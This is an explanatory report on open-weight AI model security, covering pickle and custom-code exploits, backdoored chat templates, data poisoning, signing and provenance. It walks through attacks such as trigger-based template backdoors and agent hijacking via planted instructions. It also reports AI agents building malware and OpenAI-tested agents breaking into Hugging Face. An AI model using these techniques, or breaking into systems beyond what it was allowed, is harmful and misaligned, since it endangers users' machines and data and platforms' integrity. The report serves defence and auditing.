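# The security of open-weight AI models: auditing, supply chains, hidden behaviour and hosting

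## What an open-weight model consists of, and what it means for one to be secure

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. Developers distribute them as large data files. Anyone who has the files can run the model on machines they choose, train it further and share the result. Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Alibaba's Qwen, Z.ai's GLM, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek's models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) reports that Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

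Price is a large part of the appeal of open-weight models. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, spent so much on AI models that its gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026. The margin turned positive after Harvey built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*. Other companies are more tentative. A vice president at the software company SmartBear was still working out which requests could go to an open-weight model, and PwC's global chief AI engineer had not yet seen clients use such models at scale, according to Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*.

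A company in that position will ask whether the model is secure, and it will get a range of advice: read the code, check that the files are genuine, test the model, keep it on domestic servers, avoid Chinese developers. These address different questions, which are easier to separate once it is clear what a download contains.

### What comes in the download, and what the user has to add

The Kimi K3 repository on Hugging Face holds 118 files and takes up 1.56 terabytes. Nearly all of that is the model's 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at roughly four bits each. Moonshot splits the weights across 96 files in a format called safetensors, which stores only numbers and their labels, not program code.

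The other files are tiny by comparison, but the weights are useless without them. A configuration file describes how the weights are arranged. K3 has 93 layers, most of which contain 896 "experts". These are blocks of weights, and only 16 of them process any given piece of text. A tokenizer splits text into those pieces, called tokens, and gives each a number from a vocabulary of about 160,000. A chat template lays out the conversation (the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the results of any tools) as a single text, with markers between the parts.

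Kimi K2.6, an earlier model, has its chat template in a separate 112-line file, as a third party's copy on Hugging Face shows. In K3, Python code inside the tokenizer does the same job. When a contributor proposed a new tokenizer for K3 that omitted the template, a reviewer on Hugging Face found that chat formatting stopped working. Every chat request passes through this part of the download, so someone who edits it can insert an instruction into every conversation without changing the weights.

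Some repositories also contain programs. Moonshot AI's official K3 page is labelled "custom_code", and its instructions for Transformers, a common library for running models, include turning on the "trust_remote_code" setting. This setting lets the library run Python code from the repository on the user's machine.

To run the model, the user also needs serving software, which loads the weights and turns requests into answers. Moonshot's page gives instructions for two such programs, vLLM and SGLang. The user must also have hardware with enough memory, ranging from a laptop for the smallest models to a data centre for the largest.

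A user who wants the model to act as well as answer adds one more layer, an agent. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes a wrapper program that sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command. The model only writes text, so it selects a tool by naming it in a specially structured reply. The wrapper runs the tool with whatever permissions the user has granted and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

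### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights secret, and customers send their requests to machines that the developer controls. Users of an open-weight model don't have to rely on the developer's machines, but they learn little about how the developer made the model. Few developers release fully open models, for which they also publish the training data, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from partway through training.

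People often call any downloadable model "open source", but the term is disputed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source software, also defines open source AI. Version 1.0 of that definition requires the weights, the code, and "data information", meaning a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot legally share, and intermediate checkpoints are optional, so a model can meet the definition without being fully open. Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objects that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense.

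Schneier's point is persuasive for security, because an auditor looking for a few planted examples needs the training data itself, and a description of the dataset will not contain them. But the data may not be enough. Rescorla considers it hard to verify that a model is not malicious even when all of its training data is public.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight" rather than "open source". K3's licence lets people modify and redistribute the model, with conditions for large commercial users. Under the licence, Moonshot supplies the software and its output "as is" and disclaims liability for both.

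A derivative is a model that someone makes from another model. The maker may train the original further, merge it with a second model, compress it or convert it to a new file format. Derivatives can come from the original developer. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), and GLM-5.2's developer offers it both at 16 bits per weight and in a smaller 8-bit version (*GLM 5*, GitHub). Derivatives can also come from a customer, such as Harvey, and very often come from strangers on Hugging Face.

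Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people tend to modify and redistribute open-weight models many times, often across borders. This gives any single participant more chances to introduce a harmful behaviour and makes it harder to establish who was responsible.

### Four questions about security

"Is this model secure?" combines at least four questions:

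1. Can the files harm the machine?
2. Is this the model its maker published?
3. Will it behave as expected on every input?
4. Who can read or alter what passes through it?

Whether the files can harm the machine is an ordinary software question about the code in the download and in the serving software. That code can do damage even if the model never answers a request. Checking whether the model is the one its maker published takes comparison and record-keeping. Together these make up the model's provenance, the verifiable record of who made it, what they made it from, and how anyone has changed it since.

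A model's behaviour is much harder to determine. Rescorla observes that nobody can reliably predict what a model will do with a new input, even one very similar to its training examples, and that many models respond differently to the same input on different occasions. The worst case for a user is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that appears only in response to a trigger, which may be a particular word, phrase, topic or context. No one can try every input, so a tester who does not know the trigger may never find it.

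Whether someone can read or alter what travels between the user and the weights, in either direction, depends more on machines, contracts and laws than on the model.

Answering one question may not answer the others. A virus scanner could find no malware in the files of a model that its developer had trained to sabotage certain customers. If the files exactly match the developer's originals, they also contain any backdoor the model had at release.

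Official guidance instead divides the subject by the parts of a supply chain. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) issued jointly with agencies from seven other countries, has headings for data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) updated its version in March 2026. This division suits a buyer who has suppliers to interview, because each heading comes with questions to ask them. It is less useful for judging a safeguard, because tampering with the data and tampering with the finished model can both produce the same backdoor.

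In ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, Assaf Morag of the security company Flare suggests asking where the model runs, what data leaves the organisation, who operates the infrastructure, how updates arrive and whether anyone can audit the model independently. The first three questions concern who can read or alter the traffic, so a company could answer them fully without learning how the model behaves.

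### Who could cause the harm

Six parties are in a position to harm the user of an open-weight model, and they have access to different things.

| Party | What it controls | What it could do to the user |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Training, the weights, the code in the official repository | Train in a backdoor or ship harmful code |
| A poisoner of training data | Some of the material that the developer collects | Teach the model a behaviour the developer never intended |
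| The uploader of a derivative | Every file in that copy | Change the weights, template or code under a familiar name |
| The hosting company | The machines and the serving software | Read or keep requests, alter answers, substitute another model |
| A state | Legal power over any of the parties above | Order them to disclose data or to change something |
| An outsider who hijacks an agent | Text that the agent will read | Turn the agent's permissions against its owner |

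Poisoning means putting chosen examples into training data so that the model learns an unwanted behaviour. An honest developer can release a poisoned model without knowing it. Agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, happens when the model is in use. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the agent follows them. The attacker needs no access to the weights or the servers. Rescorla attributes the weakness to the fact that language models receive the user's instructions and the material to work on as a single stream of text, and the markers between them do not reliably stop the model from confusing the two.

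One company can hold several of these roles. Moonshot developed K3 and also sells access to it on its own service, so it is both developer and host for those customers. Other companies also host K3. NVIDIA runs it as a trial service under its own terms and states that it neither owns nor developed the model, and Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter in July 2026. States have used their power over hosts. Rescorla cites a court order that required OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the *New York Times*.

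Models can also cause harm without an attacker, because they make mistakes. Rescorla notes that these mistakes help hide planted faults, since a deliberate error looks much like an ordinary one.

The concern here is the risk to the person running an open-weight model. Misuse, where that person is the attacker and the victims are other people, is a separate subject. Someone who downloads a model can discard the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and much of Casper and colleagues' discussion is about making that harder.

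### One company and its coding model

Suppose a software company chooses Kimi K2.7 Code, a Moonshot model for programming. This example doesn't imply any suspicion of the model. The company runs the model on its own servers and connects it to an agent that can read the company's source code repositories, edit files and run tests.

The first risk is in the software, and it arises before the model generates any output. The files on Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.7 Code* page include several Python programs, the longest 78.6 kilobytes. An engineer can read these, so a code audit is well suited to this part of the problem. The serving software needs the same attention. NCSC-NZ describes a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware too.

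That page is also a user's copy, not Moonshot's own. The company can check whether the copy is exact by comparing digital fingerprints of its files with those of the official release. But if the model is too big for the company's servers, an engineer might download a compressed version from an unknown uploader. Compression changes the model's numbers, so the fingerprints won't match even if nobody has tampered with the files. The company then has to trust the uploader or compress the original itself.

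A model can also write insecure code. Rescorla gives the example of a coding model that someone has tuned to do this only when it works for specific organisations. The company could test the model on a hundred old bugs, get good results, and still miss such a backdoor if none of the bugs contained the trigger. In ITPro, Sai Molige of the security company Forescout recommends scanning all generated code bound for production, whichever model wrote it. A scanner catches only flaws it recognises, whether malicious or accidental.

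An attacker could hijack even a perfectly honest model. For example, they might file a bug report containing hidden instructions, and an agent that reads it might copy out passwords from the repository.

Running the model in-house keeps the company's source code away from an outside model host. If the company rented access instead, the host would receive whatever code the agent sent, and could change the answers for this one customer. But an agent on the company's own servers may still have an internet connection, which a backdoor or a hijacker could use to send the code out. Rescorla advises assuming that the model is as malicious as it could be, and deciding accordingly what the agent may access or change. For this company, that might mean no open internet access and a human review of every change, so the agent could not look up documentation online or finish a job on its own.

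## What auditing code can establish about a model

Being open to inspection is a reason to trust some parts of an open-weight model's download, but not all of them. People often argue that because anyone can inspect an open model, somebody will find its flaws, and the model will therefore be secure. Programmers have made the same argument about open source software for decades, and it has real force there.

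Microsoft's February 2026 research on backdoors treats a model's code and its weights as separate problems. Tampering with the code is a form of malware, and the first defences against it are the usual software practices and malware scanners. But an attacker can train a hidden behaviour into the weights without adding any malicious code. The claim that anyone can inspect the model therefore holds for its code but barely for its weights.

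The fact that anyone can inspect even the code is far from a guarantee that somebody will find and fix its flaws. People have to read the files and recognise a flaw, and then the fix has to reach everyone who already has a copy. Incidents and experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how often that happens.

### Weights files that run code

Some weights files are also programs. They use pickle, the built-in way of saving objects to disk in Python, the language of most AI software. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when someone loads the file. The instructions can import and call Python functions. This is useful for rebuilding complicated objects, but it also lets an attacker write a file that runs commands on the user's machine during loading, before the model has answered anything.

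*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyTorch, a popular library for building models, adopted pickle in 2018 and that much of the industry followed. The safetensors format avoids pickle's security problem because its files contain no instructions to execute. GGUF, a single-file format used mostly for compressed models, is also a data format.

Pickle files are still in use. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month. A buyer who insists on safetensors or GGUF can therefore avoid pickle for most, but not all, recent models.

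Users who need a pickle file can open it with a restricted loader, which blocks any function not on an approved list. They can also run a scanner, which checks the file before it is loaded and reports anything suspicious. Most scanners also rely on lists of functions, and these lists cause many false alarms. When Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, it wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. In an earlier evaluation, a restricted loader called PickleBall blocked 51 of 252 harmless models. Of the 8,859 pickle files with scan results, Hugging Face had labelled about a third "caution", which leaves the decision to a user who may know nothing about Python's internals.

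The lists also miss real attacks. Liu and colleagues found 22 routes by which five common AI libraries end up opening a pickle file, and existing scanners missed 19 of them. They also collected 133 functions from ordinary Python libraries that an attacker could misuse, and 89% got past even the best scanner. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested new attacks on ten scanners and four model-sharing sites. One attack had an evasion rate of 63% across the scanners and also got past PyTorch's restricted loader, which is on by default.

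DITTO, a scanner by Qin and colleagues, judges a function by how a file uses it rather than by its name. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. That is a large improvement, but its designers already knew about the attacks in the benchmark. Earlier scanners also did well until someone invented a new attack. Changing the file format seems more promising than trying to keep scanners ahead of new attacks.

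### Programs that come with the model

A repository can hold its weights in safetensors and still include Python programs, as the Kimi K3 repository does. When a new model arranges its calculations in a way that the standard libraries don't support, developers supply the missing code so that each user doesn't have to write it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), including those of prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1.

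Once the user turns on "trust_remote_code", the code in the model's repository runs with the user's permissions. Siddiq and colleagues read roughly 600 developer discussions and found that many people misunderstood the setting. Some thought it only let the library load the model's metadata.

The same team ran standard code-checking tools over the files that could run during loading. One tool, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its warnings were about a minor habit in error checking. Another tool, which searches for known signatures, including those of malware, found matches in 7% of the repositories, but four-fifths of the matches were to the signature of a 3D graphics format. These results point to careless programming and false matches far more than to malice. An auditor who relies on such tools will spend most of the time on warnings that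 don't matter.

Of the five model-sharing sites in the study, only Hugging Face scanned uploads comprehensively, and none ran custom code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access.

A campaign that began in September 2026 got past Hugging Face's scanning. Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the company Pluto Security had found 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. Together they had more than 32,000 downloads, though Pluto warned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers. The most popular repository, with 28,412 downloads, contained no model, only a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Scanners from two security companies checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and missed what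 the script did. After Hugging Face and the Chinese site ModelScope removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

This case fits poorly with the argument from openness. Anyone could have opened the public repository and noticed that it held no model. Pluto caught the campaign, but it found the first wave through backup files the attacker had mistakenly left in a test account.

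ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November the security company JFrog found an AI agent uploading fake models to Hugging Face. The models stole passwords and keys from any machine that loaded them with custom code enabled. The agent tested the first one on itself and posted its own keys online. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog knew of no real victim. But the site had shown no warning for one of the fake models, which contained no weights. If agents can produce such repositories, attackers can try many variations.

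Leaving "trust_remote_code" off is a sensible default, but it only works if the library enforces the setting. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports three flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library mainly for image-generating models. The flaws let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, June 2026) reports another Hugging Face flaw that malicious models could use to run code. Users therefore have to keep the library up to date as well as read the repository.

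### Instructions in the chat template

The chat template that formats each conversation is often a small program too. Most templates use Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, so someone who edits a template can make it add an instruction only when the user's message contains a certain phrase. The user never sees the added instruction, and the model treats it as coming from its operator.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested backdoors that they added to the chat templates of eighteen models from seven families, leaving the weights unchanged. When the trigger phrase appeared, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The researchers measured no loss of accuracy when the phrase was absent.

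The researchers also tried to hijack models working as agents. On one benchmark, this succeeded 69% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. They attributed Qwen's lower rate to the way it writes out its reasoning, not to refusals. Defences that screen incoming messages and documents for hidden instructions made no real difference, because the template's text never passes through them. The one defence that cut the success rate also left the agent unable to do its normal work.

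The edited files passed Hugging Face's security scans. Those scans look for malware signatures and unsafe formats, and a template is plain text.

However, templates are plain text, so a user can compare the one in a downloaded copy with the developer's own, line by line, and easily spot an added condition. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this, but it gives false alarms when an organisation has customised its template for good reasons. Automated searches for suspicious patterns avoid some of those false alarms, but an attacker who expects such a search can disguise the addition.

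Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates in the over 1.8 million GGUF files they counted on Hugging Face in April 2026. Some run to hundreds of lines, but a small team could plausibly read them all.

By November attackers were using edited templates. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two uploaders, with 2,428 downloads in total. When a trigger phrase appeared, one uploader's templates instructed any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The other uploader had hidden a Windows trojan in two files, in a part that the serving software never reads. Loading the model did not start the trojan, so the template made the model begin every reply with a command that would start it if the user ran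 it.

The safetensors loader rejects files with unread space at the end, so an attacker could not have hidden the trojan there. But safetensors models also come with chat templates, which an attacker can edit just as easily.

Five models in 3.27 million is a very low rate, although it includes only what the scan could recognise. More troubling is that the uploader of the trojan published the files with harmless templates and altered them days later. Someone who read the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong. An audit applies to one version of the files, so the user has to keep that version, which file fingerprints can confirm, and repeat the audit after every update.

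Removing a bad file from one site leaves the other copies in place. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but an exact copy of one file, with 173 downloads, was still available through Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. It also notes that anyone who had already downloaded a file still had it.

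### Flaws in the serving software

The argument from openness works best for serving software. vLLM, Ollama and llama.cpp publish their source code, outsiders study it, and maintainers usually announce serious flaws together with fixes.

llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, used to run chat templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could execute commands on the machine. The developers fixed this in May 2024. The fix does not prevent the attack that Fogel and colleagues tested, because their templates used only permitted features and changed what the model read. ThreatRoundup notes that the Transformers library runs templates in a sandbox but that some model servers still do not.

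Ollama and vLLM have had serious flaws as well. In 2024 the security company Wiz disclosed one in Ollama that could let an attacker take over an exposed server, and the maintainers fixed it within days. In April 2025 vLLM's maintainers disclosed that an optional component for moving data between machines accepted pickle data over the network, which let anyone who could reach the component run code on the server. A company could have been vulnerable even if it had never downloaded a model in pickle format, so checking a model's files does not replace checking the software that runs them.

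### Why reading the code says little about the weights

Suppose the software company's engineers choose a coding model in safetensors, read the Python files, compare the template with the developer's and update the servers. They have good reason to think that the files won't harm the company's machines, but they have learned almost nothing about what the model will write.

In ordinary software, anyone who reads the source code can see a line that sends passwords to an unfamiliar address. If a model writes insecure code for one particular customer, that tendency lies in the combined effect of a great many weights, each of which means very little on its own. The code that runs the model does the same arithmetic whether or not the model has a backdoor, so an auditor could understand every line of that code and still not know whether a backdoor exists.

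A closer comparison might be a compiled program, the machine-readable version that companies ship when they keep their source code secret. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that models are even harder to inspect. With enough effort, it says, an analyst can work backwards from a compiled program to a total description of its behaviour, while for model weights "we have nowhere close to this capability". "Total" overstates what is possible for a large program, but the difference is real, because each instruction in a compiled program has a documented effect and the analyst can follow the instructions one at a time.

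Besides learned backdoors, a model's weights can hide ordinary malware. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, describe EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration in which researchers stored malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights with little effect on its performance. Such malware does nothing until another program extracts and runs it, so an auditor can look for that program. A learned backdoor needs no other program, and Verma and Patel conclude that code review, automated code analysis and software inventories are all poorly suited to finding such backdoors.

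Semgrep also reported in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. This is only partly reassuring, because people lack reliable ways to check for poisoning.

### Thompson's compiler and the training run

An auditor who can't read the finished product could examine what went into it. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" why this may not be enough.

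Thompson wrote about the compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. He imagined altering a compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it translated the program that checks passwords at login. The login program's source code would look clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would see the alteration. Since an existing version of a compiler usually translates the next one, Thompson also made the altered compiler recognise its own source code and insert the alterations again. He could then delete them from the source code and each new compiler would still contain them, though a review of both programs' source code would find nothing.

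Semgrep applies the lesson to AI, arguing that a user has to trust everything that went into building the model, as well as the published parts. The comparison holds well in this respect. Even if a developer published flawless training code and data, an auditor would need some assurance that the developer had used them and that nobody had interfered with the training run. The auditor would also have to ask about earlier models. Kimi K3.1 Pro began as K3, and developers often train new models on text generated by older ones, so an unwanted behaviour could come from a model that is not in the repository.

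But compilers are easier to check than training runs. The computer scientist David Wheeler later developed a test for Thompson's attack. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the source code accurately describes the suspect compiler, the final output should match that compiler bit for bit, and any difference needs an explanation. The test works only if a compiler always produces the same output from the same input, and large training runs generally aren't repeatable in this way.

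An auditor can also judge a compiler's output against the source code, which specifies what the program should do. A training dataset doesn't specify how a model should respond to a new request, so the model can behave in ways nobody intended even when its developers trained it honestly, and an auditor has no clear description of correct behaviour to compare it with.

Thompson removed the evidence of his attack from the source code, but poisoned examples stay in the training data, where an auditor who has the data could at least find them.

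### What fully open models add

For most open-weight models, nobody outside the developer has the training data. Nathan Lambert observed that many companies could not use Qwen or DeepSeek, even on their own servers, because the models were Chinese. Responding in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Willison (2025) called the lack of training data the root problem, because without it nobody can conclusively rule out that such a model would add backdoors to the code it generates. Lambert saw an opening for models with permissive licences, including OLMo, which his own team develops at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

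OLMo is a fully open model, as is Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in 2025. An auditor can search the training data of such a model for a web address, a company name or a piece of code. If the model produces a strange answer, Ai2's OLMoTrace tool can find passages in the training data that match parts of the answer word for word. Intermediate checkpoints can show roughly when a behaviour appeared during training, which narrows down the data that could have caused it.

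Searches of training data work best when the auditor already suspects something. Otherwise, the auditor is looking for unknown examples among trillions of words. Semgrep cites research by Anthropic in which a small number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a backdoor, and larger models did not need more of them. The same few examples are therefore harder to find in a bigger dataset.

Publishing everything also makes it possible, in principle, to repeat the training and see whether the same model comes out. The cost of this is considerable. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

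6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need about 4.4 million hours to do this. Thousands of chips could share the work, but at two dollars per chip-hour it would still cost around $9 million, not counting staff or failed attempts. A government or a large company could pay that to check a model it planned to use widely, but the software company with its coding agent could not.

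Repeating the training run would probably not produce identical weights. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and these differences grow over the course of training. Engineers can sometimes force a fixed order on identical hardware, but this usually slows training. The auditor also needs exactly the same data. Apertus's developers published the scripts that prepare theirs, but the scripts are useful only while the original collections remain available. If the two sets of weights differ, the auditor has to compare how the models behave, and a backdoor could stay hidden in both unless the auditor happens to try the trigger.

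If an auditor faithfully repeated the training and the new model matched the original, the auditor would have good evidence that the developer had described the training honestly. But if someone had poisoned the published data, both models would have the backdoor, because they would have learned from the same examples.

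## Knowing which model you have: provenance, signing and bills of materials

Few buyers can afford to repeat a training run, so most rely on records of where a model came from. A file has integrity if nobody has changed it since some earlier point. It is authentic if it came from the publisher named on it. Provenance covers the model's whole history, including what its maker built it from.

A model can be intact and authentic even when its provenance is unclear. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, released the model Composer 2. Customers had no reason to doubt that it came from Cursor, but the announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

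### How a developer signs a model

The first step in checking a file's integrity is to calculate its hash, a digital fingerprint of its contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash whether the file is a short template or a terabyte of weights. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A user who knows the correct hash can therefore check a download without having the original file.

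But someone who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash displayed next to it. Digital signatures address this. The publisher signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

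1. The publisher's signing program calculates a hash for every file, including the configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights.
2. It writes a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list pairing each file's path with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest and puts the result in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The user's program recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

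A single signature would cover all 118 of Kimi K3's files, so verification would fail if an attacker edited the chat template but not the weights.

Publishers can sign models with their own keys, with company certificates, or through Sigstore, a free service that means they don't have to guard a private key for years. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links this identity to a temporary key, and records the event in a public log. To verify a model, the user specifies the identity and provider they expect, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show.

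Two model-sharing sites, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, already use the standard, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). All signatures rely on cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name any algorithm.

### What a valid signature leaves unproved

Anyone can sign a model. The person who hid a Windows trojan in files on Hugging Face could have signed them with a valid signature. A signature only helps a user who already knows which identity the real developer signs with, preferably from a source other than the download page.

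A signature also does not show whether a version is still safe to use. After a developer fixes a dangerous flaw in the repository's code, the signature on the old version usually remains valid, so an attacker could offer users the old files.

The larger gap is the lack of information about how the developer made the model. Maruseac and colleagues list training data sources, model version and hardware as information the format does not yet include. Google (2025) likewise describes signing as a foundation and tamper-proof records about models as a later goal. Such records would still be the developer's own account, so a signature would prove who made a statement about training data but not whether it is true.

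Signing is still worth doing because the user then has to trust the developer, but not every website, mirror and employee between the developer and the user's machine.

### Names, conversions and merges

Most people find a model by its name, which on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. The fake Qwen2 repositories relied on a familiar name.

A correct name can also lead to the wrong person. In 2025 researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that they could register Hugging Face account names that earlier users had given up. Model catalogues run by Google and Microsoft still pointed to some of these names. When the researchers deployed one of the listed models, they received their own replacement, which ran their code. A user can guard against this by specifying the hash of the exact version they want. The new owner of the name would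 not have that version, so the download would fail.

Converted models are harder to verify because their hashes never match the original's. The uploader can sign a compressed copy, which shows who is responsible for it but not that it came from the official weights. A user can check the copy by repeating the conversion, since the same program with the same settings should usually produce the same file. This takes fairly little compute, but the user has to download and store the full model, which they may have been trying to avoid.

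For many derivatives, nobody has recorded which model they came from. Hugging Face has a field for a model's parent, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the answer. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that over 60% of models on the site have no documented parent. Merged models are especially hard to trace, since each may combine several parents that are themselves merges. If someone finds a backdoor in one model, there may be no list of the others that inherited it.

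### The integrity of models after the Hugging Face break-in

A platform's own hashes and version histories are only as reliable as the platform. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company also checked its published software packages and found them clean. In a later, more detailed account, it reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*).

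This is reassuring, but Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents had obtained write permissions, and that finding no unauthorised package does not mean nobody had the access to publish one.

Users mostly have to trust Hugging Face about the result. They could check it themselves if they had recorded a model's hashes before July, or if the developer had signed the model with a key it kept off the platform.

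### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor presented Composer 2 as "frontier-level coding intelligence". Within hours of the launch, a developer known as Fynn inspected the traffic from Cursor's program and found an internal model name that included "kimi-k2p5", according to VentureBeat. Cursor confirmed the connection to Kimi the same day, and a co-founder said leaving it out of the announcement had been a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model under a commercial licence, through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

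Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and says Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on their knowledge of code, how well they predicted Cursor's own codebase, and their ability to keep track of changing information. Cursor then trained it further on a large dataset, mostly code, and used reinforcement learning to reward good results on programming tasks. A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the total computing went into the Kimi base.

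There is no suggestion that Kimi K2.5 contained anything harmful. But a customer with a rule against Chinese models, or one who wanted to know about flaws found in Kimi, lacked the information to act. Signing would not have helped, because Cursor's signature on Composer 2 would have been genuine.

The discovery also depended on luck. The name Fynn found was only a label, which Cursor could have changed. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. In a joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China later noted that the Chinese base became public only after an outside developer identified it (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). The committees warned that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into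 other products without disclosing its origin.

### Inferring a model's ancestry

When records are missing, the weights contain evidence of a model's origin. Developers start training a new model from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with weights that don't correspond, even if they have the same design. Because further training usually changes the weights only slightly, a derivative tends to resemble its parent far more closely than it would by chance.

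Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares models by sampling 100 to 300 megabytes from the same positions in each model, instead of downloading about 15 gigabytes. One of its measures is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two sets of weights follow the same pattern and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A version of Mistral-7B compressed to about four bits per weight scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

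They tested the tool on models whose publishers had documented the parents. It identified the correct parent for all 13 models in the main test and made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. Even if every comparison were independent, results from samples this small would be compatible with a false-match rate of nearly 3% and with missing one parent in five. Hugging Face hosts nearly three million models, so a 3% error rate would produce many false matches.

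To interpret a score, an auditor also needs to know how similar unrelated models usually are. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was a derivative. Bin Adil and Aamir say that people argued over the figure for days until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

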